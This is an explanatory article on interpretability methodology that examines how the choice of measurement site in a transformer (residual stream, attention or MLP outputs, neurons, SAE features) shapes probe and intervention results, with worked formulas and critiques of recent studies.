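# How the choice of measurement site inside a network affects conclusions about what a model knows

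## Where a transformer's representations can be read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To make this prediction, it computes a long series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers read these vectors to find out what the model represents about its input, and their conclusions can depend on which vector they read.

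Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The model answered YES every time, although only half of the conclusions followed. Yet a simple classifier that took its input from layer 18, a middle layer, separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

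The model's answers alone suggest that it cannot judge validity at all, but measurements at layer 18 suggest that it can. To work out what each measurement supports, we need to know what lies between layer 18 and the answer.

### Inside one layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different weights. This section uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as its example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family, lists the 8B model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

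The model first looks up each prompt token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every attention block and MLP block (a small feed-forward network) adds its output. Let $r^{(0)}$ be the embedding and $r^{(i)}$ the residual stream after layer $i$.

Each layer begins by making a normalized copy of the residual stream. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and rescales each coordinate $k$ by a learned factor $\gamma_k$:

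$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\frac{1}{d}\sum_{l=1}^{d}x_l^2}}$$

Here $d$ is 4,096 and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean.) Early transformers normalized each block's output, while modern ones normalize its input, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Only the normalized copy enters the attention block, and the residual stream itself stays unnormalized.

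The attention block is the one part of the layer where information moves between token positions. It has 32 heads that work in parallel. Write $u_k$ for the normalized copy at position $k$. At position $j$, head $h$ computes a weight $\alpha^{h}_{jk}$ for every position up to and including $j$, and adds up what a matrix $W^{h}_V$ extracts from each of them:

$$o^{h}_j=\sum_{k\le j}\alpha^{h}_{jk}\,W^{h}_V u_k$$

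The weights are positive and sum to 1. Each head yields 128 numbers. The block strings the 32 results together into one vector of 4,096 and multiplies it by a further matrix, the output projection. The product is the attention output $a^{(i)}$, and the block adds it to the residual stream:

$$r^{(i,\mathrm{mid})}=r^{(i-1)}+a^{(i)}$$

Now the layer makes a second normalized copy, $v=\mathrm{Norm}(r^{(i,\mathrm{mid})})$, for the MLP block. Llama's MLP is of the gated kind, for which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give a formula that amounts to this:

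$$h^{(i)}=\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}v)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}v),\qquad m^{(i)}=W_{\mathrm{down}}h^{(i)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The matrices $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ stretch the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The entries of $h^{(i)}$ are the MLP activations, or neurons. The down-projection $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ brings the vector back to 4,096 numbers, the MLP output, which the block adds to the stream:

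$$r^{(i)}=r^{(i,\mathrm{mid})}+m^{(i)}$$

After 32 rounds, the residual stream is a plain sum of 65 vectors: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. The model normalizes this sum once more (the final norm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

$$y=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(r^{(32)})$$

A token with a higher logit is more probable. Researchers also use a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's last two operations, the final layer normalization and the unembedding, to middle layers to read them as words.

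### Naming and counting the sites

Zhang and colleagues omit normalization from their residual stream formulas for simplicity, as does much of the literature. But anyone counting the places where a vector can be read has to include it.

| Vector | Symbol | Length in Llama 3.1 8B | Copies per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering a layer | $r^{(i-1)}$ | 4,096 | 32 |
| Its normalized copy, the input to attention | $u$ | 4,096 | 32 |
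| Attention output | $a^{(i)}$ | 4,096 | 32 |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | $r^{(i,\mathrm{mid})}$ | 4,096 | 32 |
| Its normalized copy, the input to the MLP | $v$ | 4,096 | 32 |
| MLP activations | $h^{(i)}$ | 14,336 | 32 |
| MLP output | $m^{(i)}$ | 4,096 | 32 |
| Residual stream after the last layer | $r^{(32)}$ | 4,096 | 1 |
| The same vector after the final norm | $\mathrm{Norm}(r^{(32)})$ | 4,096 | 1 |

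That makes 226 vectors per token, or 22,600 for a prompt of 100 tokens. Reading each head separately, before the output projection, would add 102,400 vectors for the same prompt.

A site is the place in a network where someone reads a representation. Specifying one requires the component, the layer, the token position, and whether the reading comes before or after normalization. The description "layer 18, last token" could refer to any of seven vectors, so a full specification would be "residual stream, after layer 18, last prompt token, before normalization."

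Published descriptions are often imprecise about where a representation was read. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), a comparison of 104 models, lists Llama 3.1 8B with 33 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer, while Meta's report gives 32 layers and an MLP width of 14,336. The paper probably counts the embedding as a layer, which gives 33 residual stream vectors per token, and it seems to use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the residual stream. A reader who took "neuron" in its usual sense of an MLP unit would look for the result in the wrong vector.

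Software documentation can cause the same trouble. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a page about a library for reading and altering vectors inside models, lists the reading point `attn.hook_out` as both the residual stream after attention ($r^{(i,\mathrm{mid})}$) and the attention output ($a^{(i)}$). The two vectors have the same length, so confusing them would not trigger an error message.

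### Reading a site with a linear probe

The commonest way to read a site is to train a small classifier, a probe, on the vectors found there. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$\hat{y}=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where $x$ is the vector at the site, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher runs the model on examples with known labels, stores $x$ for each, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $\hat{y}$ matches the labels as well as it can. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

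A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels on a few thousand examples, including random ones. Only its score on held-out examples is informative, and the choice of what to hold out matters. Villuri and colleagues used 600 logic problems in their test, with 30 proof structures each written out in 20 subject areas. A random split would have put the same structures in both the training and test sets, so they trained on 29 structures, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until each structure had been held out once.

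Their 0.96 is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three valid conclusions get probe scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two invalid ones get 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and an AUROC of 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC, because only the order counts.

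This last property explains much of the puzzle in the opening case. Villuri and colleagues also subtracted the model's logit for NO from its logit for YES, without using a probe. This difference ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was positive on every trial, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always said YES. Moving the cut-off from zero to a single value fitted on other proof structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the apparent gap between layer 18 and the output thus came from scoring the layer by its ranking and the output by its accuracy. When both are scored by AUROC, layer 18 gets 0.964 and the output gets 0.887.

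Whether 0.96 is a high score depends on the comparison, as Belinkov (2021) says of a probe score of 87.8 in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Probes recover a surprising amount even from networks with random weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control that gives the probe random labels to learn and subtracts that score from the real one, since a probe that merely memorizes does well on both. Villuri and colleagues used comparisons that suit their task better. Word overlap between premises and conclusion reached 0.759. A probe scored 0.817 when the model saw only the conclusion, and 0.962 when it also saw the premises. So about two thirds of the improvement over guessing requires no logic, presumably because a sentence with an inserted negation tends to look odd by itself. Calling a property "decodable" at a site is useful only if it means that a stated kind of probe predicts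 the property there better than stated baselines do.

*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, uses a fairly typical protocol in which many decisions affect one reported figure. It takes the vector at the last token of a question and its answer, and trains a separate probe at every layer to tell right answers from wrong ones. It then selects the layer with the best AUROC on a development set and reports that probe's average score on correct answers. In a 32-layer model, this figure would describe the best of 32 sites at one token position, out of thousands of sites across the prompt.

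### Changing what is at a site

A probe doesn't change the model's computation, but an intervention replaces the vector $x$ at some site with another vector $\tilde{x}$ during a run, and the later layers then run with the replacement in place. The effect, relative to an unmodified run, is $F(\tilde{x})-F(x)$, where $F$ is a number taken from the output, such as the logit of the right answer.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to an activation $x$, giving $\tilde{x}=x+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) notes in its account of earlier methods that $v$ often comes from a linear probe.

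Patching replaces the vector at one site with the vector from the same site in a run on a different input. In the best-known example, which Zhang and colleagues recount, Meng and colleagues (2022) added noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle". They then copied vectors back from a run without the noise, one site at a time, to see which restored the answer.

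Ablation removes all or part of $x$, most simply by setting $\tilde{x}$ to zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the average of $x$ over a dataset instead, since zero can be a value that the later layers never receive in normal operation. Ablation can also remove only the component along one direction $v$ of length 1 and leave the rest of the vector intact: $\tilde{x}=x-(v\cdot x)v$.

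### Three questions about one vector

"Does the model know it?" can mean at least three things, and the methods above do not answer them equally well.

In the strict sense, a vector contains information about a property if some method, however powerful, could recover the property from it. This is often true but uninformative. Everything inside the model is a function of the prompt, so if the premises settle whether a conclusion follows, the embeddings of all the tokens together already contain the information needed to determine the answer before the first layer runs. Later layers can move that information to another position or lose it, but they cannot add to it.

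Whether a simple probe can extract the information depends on the layer it reads. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the probe scored at most 0.60 through layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16. The prompt was the same throughout, but by layer 16 the network had brought the relevant information to one token position and put it in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

Even a simple probe may compute part of the answer it appears to read. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that recovered the correct result of a sum with over 90% accuracy, including when the model printed a wrong one. The paper also raises the possibility that the probes learned to add the two numbers, which the vector holds. Low scores are ambiguous too, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, either the information is missing or the probe is too weak to extract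 it.

A good probe score does not show that the model uses the information. Belinkov describes training models with Ravichander and Hovy on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that researchers should remove or change the information and check whether later computation changes as expected.

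The state from which a model produces its answer can contain information that the model doesn't use in that answer. *RepProbe* (2026) tested whether video language models can count repeated actions, and compared the models' answers with those of a linear probe on that state. The probe was far more accurate, even though it was no more powerful than the unembedding, which is also linear. The models' answers clustered on a few numbers regardless of the true count.

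Some studies define "use" more narrowly. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) gives each layer one score for what a linear probe can decode and another for what the model's own unembedding decodes, and calls the latter "used information". The second score takes little compute at every layer, but unlike an intervention, it can entirely miss information in a middle layer that the next attention block depends on.

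Interventions also need careful interpretation. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked the small model Llama-3.2-1B to count a list of ten "apple"s, and it answered 8. Linear probes on the residual stream predicted the true count almost perfectly at every layer after the embedding, and zeroing the output of a single late MLP block changed the wrong answer. The ablation is good evidence that this block helps to produce the 8, but weaker evidence about the count that the probes found. The probes may have detected prompt length instead, because there were only 13 repeated-word prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and more repetitions made the prompt longer. Showing that the model uses a count would require changing the count represented at the probed site, keeping the length fixed, and checking whether the answer changes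 to match.

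## Choosing between the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP blocks

Most probing studies read the residual stream. Some recent studies report that probes work better on the outputs of attention or MLP blocks, sometimes by a wide margin. This seems odd because the residual stream is the running sum of those outputs and should contain any information in them.

### What a block output can contain

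An MLP block computes its output $m^{(i)}$ at a token position from the residual stream at that same position, $r^{(i,\mathrm{mid})}$, and from nothing else. If two prompts produce the same stream there, they produce the same output. The output therefore cannot hold more information about a property $Y$ than the stream that entered the block:

$$I(Y;m^{(i)})\le I(Y;r^{(i,\mathrm{mid})})$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

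The inequality covers every way of extracting $Y$, and a linear probe is only one of them. Suppose two coordinates of the stream, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are each either 1 or −1, and the property is whether they agree. Any weighted sum gives opposite scores to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a linear probe always has an AUROC of 0.5. But one neuron in a gated MLP like Llama's can compute $\mathrm{SiLU}(s_1)\,s_2$ (leaving out normalization). This equals 0.73 or 0.27 when the coordinates agree and −0.73 or −0.27 when they differ, so a linear probe on the MLP output can reach an AUROC of 1.

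A probe on the residual stream after the block would work just as well, provided the block writes its result in a direction that the stream wasn't already using. The comparison therefore depends on whether the researcher reads the stream before or after the block's output is added. The addition can also destroy information. If the stream holds +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the block writes the opposite values in the same direction, the two cancel, and the property is perfectly readable from the block output but gone from the stream that leaves the block. Exact cancellation must be rare, but partial cancellation is easy to imagine.

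Attention blocks, unlike MLP blocks, bring in information from other positions. In a prompt that ends with "True or false?", the embedding of the final question mark is the same whatever statement came before it, so a probe on that embedding can do no better than chance. The first attention block's output at that position can depend on the statement. An attention output can therefore hold information that the stream at the same position lacked before the block. Once the block's output is added to the stream, the stream normally holds that information too.

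### Cosine separation and probe accuracy

One way to compare sites is cosine separation, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two class means. Suppose a block output averages (1, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, −1) on harmless ones. These means are at right angles, so their separation is 1. Now add the output to a residual stream that contributes (10, 0) on every prompt. The means become (11, 1) and (11, −1), and the separation becomes

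$$1-\frac{11\cdot 11+1\cdot(-1)}{11^2+1^2}=1-\frac{120}{122}\approx 0.016$$

The separation has fallen by a factor of 61, but the difference between the means is still (0, 2). A linear probe can give the first coordinate zero weight and use only the second, so the best possible probe does exactly as well as before.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. Call the part that the two means share $c$ and half their difference $\delta$. If the means have equal length, the separation is

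$$\frac{2\|\delta\|^2}{\|c\|^2+\|\delta\|^2}$$

and a large $c$ can make it as small as you like without touching $\delta$.

A probe gets worse when noise is added along the direction in which the class means differ. Suppose that within each class the second coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The means are 2 apart, so the best probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})\approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the rest of the stream adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 to that coordinate, the total standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$ and the AUROC falls to 0.67. The cosine separation stays at 1, because the noise averages to zero and doesn't change the class means. Cosine separation is therefore an unreliable measure of how hard the task is, since it can also collapse when the task is no harder.

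Even noise along the difference is harmless if a probe can estimate it from elsewhere. If another coordinate carries the same noise and nothing else, the probe can subtract it. For bell-shaped classes with the same spread, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the means and $\Sigma$ describes how the coordinates vary together within a class. The shared part $c$ doesn't appear in it.

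The points above assume the best possible probe, but a real probe has limited data and training time. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports single values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Gradient descent can be slow to find a small signal beside a coordinate that large unless the researcher first rescales the coordinates. Large coordinates affect cosine separation even more. If both class means had a value of 8,000 in one coordinate and were a distance of 200 apart across the others, their cosine separation would be about 0.0003. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few such "rogue dimensions" dominated cosine similarity in language models.

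### A sixfold difference in Phi-3

In a LessWrong post, David Cappelli of VecP Labs argues that researchers should stop training safety probes on the residual stream. (The site's automatic screening rejected the post, citing its rule against AI-written work.) Cappelli measured the cosine separation between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. It was 0.39 in the MLP output and 0.06 in the residual stream after the layer, and Cappelli concludes that the MLP output carries a cleaner signal.

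By the formula for $c$ and $\delta$, a separation of 0.39 means that the shared part is 2.0 times as long as half the difference, and a separation of 0.06 means that it is 5.5 times as long. If the residual stream had the same class difference as the MLP output but a shared part 2.7 times as long, that alone would explain the sixfold drop, and a linear probe would work just as well. The drop could also come from real cancellation between the stream and the block output. Cosine separation can't distinguish these two explanations, and the post reports no probe accuracy that could.

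The figures would matter to someone who wants to classify prompts by their raw cosine similarity to a class mean, because a large shared part makes such a detector worse. Subtracting the overall mean first would remove most of the problem.

The data behind the figures are also limited. The script in the post defaults to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts and reads the last token of each. Six of the harmless prompts end in a question mark, but only three of the harmful ones do, so punctuation may account for part of the separation if these prompts produced the published numbers. The script also reads only the residual stream, so running it would not reproduce the 0.39.

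### Probes for harmful requests

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues had already looked inside attention blocks in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a separate probe on each attention head's activations in a LLaMA model, before the output projection, to tell true answers from false ones. They then steered the model at the heads with the best probes.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) provides the best recent evidence for probing block outputs. He, Sel and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Their chemical test sets contain 895 harmful examples and several thousand harmless ones, many of them ordinary chemistry questions from public benchmarks. The biological sets include about 7,000 harmful examples and 11,000 harmless conversations, plus a collection of harmful and harmless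 biology conversations.

At every token, the probe concatenates one kind of vector from all layers. For Llama, the result has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The paper reports that the probe has 262K parameters, twice that number. This size is consistent with reading MLP outputs, but not the longer vectors of neurons. The probe averages its token scores over windows of 16 tokens, then scores the conversation as the mean of the eight highest window averages.

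He and colleagues compare sites by log-space AUROC, which puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and counts only the range from 0.1% to 10%. This measure is much stricter than ordinary AUROC. Guessing scores about 2% instead of 50%, and their MLP probe for Llama scored 81.7% on the chemical sets instead of 98.7%.

| Test sets | Model | Best site | Lead over the residual stream, in points of log-space AUROC |
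|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Llama-3.1-8B | MLP | 12 |
| Chemical | Qwen3-8B | MLP | 6.6 |
| Chemical | Gemma-2-9B | MLP | 10.9 |
| Biological | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention | 1.5 |
| Biological | Qwen3-8B | MLP | 3.6 |
| Biological | Gemma-2-9B | Attention | 2.4 |

An appendix says that in the chemical results, MLP and attention probes beat residual stream probes by 7% to 12%, depending on the model and how tokens were pooled. That range fits the MLP better than attention, because in at least one model the MLP probe was 9.8 points ahead of the attention probe. Even if the MLP probe led the residual stream probe by the full 12 points there, the attention probe led it by only 2.2. The residual stream probably came second on Llama's biological sets, where the attention probe was 1.5 points ahead of it and up to 3.5 points ahead of the MLP probe, although the paper says that the residual stream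 "consistently underperforms".

He and colleagues chose attention for the biological sets and the MLP for the chemical ones "based on empirical performance". They used validation data to decide when to stop training, but when explaining their choice of site, they don't say which data they used. If they used the test sets, the winning site's score is somewhat too high, because the same data served both to pick the best site and to score it. That wouldn't explain a lead of 12 points, since repeated runs of the Llama probe on the chemical sets had a standard deviation of 2.6. The leads of 1.5 to 3.6 points on the biological sets are less certain.

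Why would the MLP outputs be so much better on the chemical sets? The cocktail party explanation doesn't work well here, because the residual stream probe had all the layers at once. Subtracting the stream after one layer from the stream after the next leaves exactly what the later layer wrote:

$$r^{(i)}-r^{(i-1)}=a^{(i)}+m^{(i)}$$

A linear probe can do this subtraction with its weights. From the second layer on, it could discard everything earlier layers left in the stream, leaving only the sum of each layer's attention and MLP outputs, which it could not separate. Either the attention outputs add noise that hides the signal in the MLP outputs, or the probe had the necessary information and training failed to find the right weights. The second explanation seems quite possible to me on general optimization grounds, since neighboring layers have similar streams and the useful weights must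 pick out small differences between large vectors. Training a probe on the sums $a^{(i)}+m^{(i)}$ would help decide between the two. If it matched the MLP probe, the problem would be the training.

The kind of test data may also matter. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) compared probes for many kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B. On test data similar to the training data, the attention output scored 0.90 on average and the residual stream 0.89. On data from a different distribution, the scores were 0.65 and 0.60. He and colleagues also measured how well probes transfer, since they trained their chemical probes on synthetic queries and tested them on examples from other sources. Perhaps the residual stream contains more incidental cues that work on the training data but fail elsewhere, though neither study tested this directly.

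### Where the residual stream does as well or better

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) trained probes to recognize emotions from the last token of a prompt. Most datasets had six emotions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B each text either alone or with an instruction and two solved examples. For each site, the table shows the accuracy at the best of the 32 layers.

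| Texts | Prompt | Residual stream | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of events | Text alone | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Descriptions of events | With examples | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Twitter posts | Text alone | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Twitter posts | With examples | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Dialogues | Text alone | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Dialogues | With examples | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

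With examples in the prompt, the three sites are nearly equal. The one large gap is on Twitter posts without an instruction, where attention leads by 0.11, too much to be sampling noise in a test set of 2,000 posts. A likely reason is that the last token of a bare post is its last word or punctuation mark, and the residual stream there also has to represent that token and what might follow it. The attention output consists of what the block gathered from the post. When the prompt asks for the emotion, the model needs it to predict the next word, and the difference disappears. The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of site, since changing the prompt raised residual stream accuracy on the same Twitter posts by 0.21.

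Accuracy is also steadier from layer to layer in the residual stream. On the dialogues without an instruction, accuracy in the attention output fell from 0.92 at layer 18 to 0.82 at layer 19, where accuracy in the residual stream was 1.00. An attention output contains only what one block wrote, while the residual stream keeps what earlier blocks wrote until something overwrites it. Someone who reads a block output at a single layer is therefore more likely to miss a property that the model represented a few layers earlier.

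Maheswaran and Desarkar also patched in vectors from texts with a different emotion. This often changed the model's answer when they patched the residual stream, but seldom when they patched attention or MLP outputs, even across five layers. The blocks may still play a part, because patching the residual stream replaces the whole sum accumulated at that position, while patching five MLP outputs replaces only five of its many terms.

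Probes for properties of a single word can be much more accurate on the residual stream than on attention outputs. Li and Subramani trained probes on vectors at the word's own position to predict its base form (*walk* for *walked*) and its inflection, such as past tense. In the middle layers, accuracy for the base form was about 0.6 to 0.9 in the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 in attention-head outputs. Inflection could be predicted from both, with slightly higher accuracy in the residual stream. The information argument predicts this, because a word's identity enters the residual stream with its embedding, and attention blocks don't have to copy it to the position where it already is. However, the base-form scores show little about linguistic knowledge, since probes learned random labels for each word form almost as well.

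The largest grid of sites comes from *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of a world action model, which predicts both what a robot's camera will see and what the robot should do. The researchers read nine sites in each of the model's 30 blocks, including three points on the residual stream and the MLP output. At each of these 270 sites, they trained a linear probe to tell whether an image patch belonged to the object named in the instruction or to another object. They rescaled every coordinate using the training data, so that large coordinates did not put any site at a disadvantage, and tested each probe on arrangements of objects not used in its training.

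Averaged over all 270 sites, accuracy was 51.5% in a model that tended to ignore instructions and 77.5% after training that taught it to follow them. The difference was statistically significant at 257 sites. Ji and colleagues would very likely have reached the same conclusion about the effect of the training if they had read only one site, so some conclusions depend little on the choice of site. Because these accuracies are averages over all sites, they don't show whether it is better to read the residual stream or the block outputs.

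### What "the residual stream lacks X" can mean

The same robot model provides a rare case in which the residual stream strictly lacks a property. The instruction reaches the image patches only through cross-attention, a step after self-attention in each block where image positions attend to the text. Ji and colleagues paired each image with several instructions. Before the first cross-attention step, the stream at each patch is the same under all of that image's instructions, so no probe there, however powerful, could determine which object the instruction names. This conclusion follows from the model's architecture and doesn't depend on a low probe score.

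A claim that a site lacks some information usually rests on a failed probe, but the fault may lie with the probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes on the residual stream of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token position and pools across them, was right 87.98% of the time. Both probes did best at layer 32. Someone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the residual stream hardly represents the coming answer.

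The attention probe may have worked out part of the answer itself. *Reasoning Theater* argues against this by reporting that an identical probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, but no probe could predict random labels for new questions, so the low score is not evidence either way. Even if the attention probe did compute part of the answer, its input came entirely from the residual stream. The linear probe's low score therefore supports only the narrower claim that the answer was not linearly readable with that probe and training procedure.

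## Choosing between individual neurons, block outputs and learned features

The choice of coordinates makes little difference to a linear probe. Rotating all the vectors at a site and the probe's weights in the same way leaves the predictions unchanged. But the coordinates matter a great deal to a researcher interpreting a single number in the vector, because a rotation replaces each number with a mixture of many.

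Researchers have argued for years about whether a model's concepts correspond to individual neurons, partly because they have used "neuron" to mean different values inside the model.

### Privileged bases

A basis is a set of directions such that every vector is a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way. The multiples are the vector's coordinates. In most of a transformer, the choice of basis is arbitrary. Take a rotation matrix $R$, and multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $R$ and every matrix that reads from it by $R^{\top}$. The model's outputs stay the same for every prompt, although every coordinate of the stream has changed. (RMSNorm is no obstacle. Rotation preserves the root mean square, and one can first fold the learned factors $\gamma_k$ into the matrices that read the normalized copy.)

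Nothing in the architecture makes any single coordinate of the residual stream more meaningful than a mixture of coordinates. However, single coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach values of about 8,000, which suggests that training may still favor certain coordinates.

MLP activations are different because SiLU acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two neurons have gate values of (3, −3), which SiLU turns into (2.86, −0.14). If we first rotate the gate values by 45 degrees, we get (0, −4.24), which SiLU turns into (0, −0.06). No later rotation can turn one result into the other, because their lengths differ. Elhage and colleagues (2021) called such a basis privileged, meaning that the architecture applies operations that a rotation would change, which encourages features to line up with the coordinates but does not guarantee it.

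The down-projection destroys whatever alignment there is. Here is one with four neurons and three output coordinates:

$$W_{\mathrm{down}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1&0\\1&1&-2&3\\-1&2&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If only the second neuron is active, with a value of 3, the MLP output is three times the second column, or (−3, 3, 6), so one active neuron makes all three output coordinates nonzero. If the third neuron is also active, with a value of 2, the output is (−1, −1, 8), and each coordinate mixes contributions from two neurons. Someone who studied the first output coordinate across many texts would find that it responds to whatever activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, and might well conclude that it has several unrelated functions.

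In Llama 3.1 8B, each coordinate of an MLP output is a weighted sum of the activations of 14,336 neurons. If a behavior depended on just one of these neurons, a researcher could isolate the behavior by keeping that neuron's activation, but might have to keep nearly all 4,096 coordinates to isolate it in the MLP output.

### The earlier comparison with sparse autoencoders

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. If that is right, no single neuron is a good unit of study, and researchers need another way to find the directions.

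The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites a vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned features. It computes

$$f=g\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $f$ is much longer than $x$, and training pushes most of its entries to zero while keeping the remaining ones sufficient to rebuild $x$ approximately.

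In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to build circuits, small sets of internal units that account for a behavior. They described the neurons and attention heads in earlier circuits as polysemantic, hard to interpret and therefore unsuitable for many uses. They also improved a classifier by ablating features that a person judged irrelevant to its task.

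Such work supported the belief that a circuit of neurons must be far larger than a circuit of SAE features. But according to Arora and colleagues, the neuron baseline in these comparisons consisted of coordinates of the MLP output after the down-projection, which are the tangled numbers in the example above.

Researchers still use "neuron" in different senses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the units that interpretability researchers study, uses notation in which a neuron is an entry in a layer's output vector. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for an MLP unit's activation after the nonlinearity. A claim that "neurons are polysemantic" could therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

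### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B with both kinds of "neuron". They used a grammar benchmark from Marks and colleagues, in which the model must continue a sentence with a verb that agrees with its subject. It should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder versions add a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each of the four tasks has 300 sentence pairs for finding a circuit and another 40 for testing it.

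The measured quantity $m$ is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average value over a dataset and see how much of $m$ survives. They also do the opposite and ablate only the circuit, leaving the rest, $\bar{C}$, intact. Write $m(M)$ for the value in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the value with all units ablated. With every $m$ averaged over the test sentences,

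$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \mathrm{Completeness}=\frac{m(\bar{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, somewhat confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. A circuit that yields 3.65 by itself has a faithfulness of 3.15/3.5 = 0.9. If ablating only that circuit leaves a difference of 0.85, its completeness is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1.

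Testing every possible set of units would take too long, so the researchers gave each unit an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on $m$, and kept the highest-scoring ones. They began with Integrated Gradients, the method used in most earlier work. It moves a unit in steps from its value in the altered sentence to its value in the original, averages the slope of $m$ along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in value.

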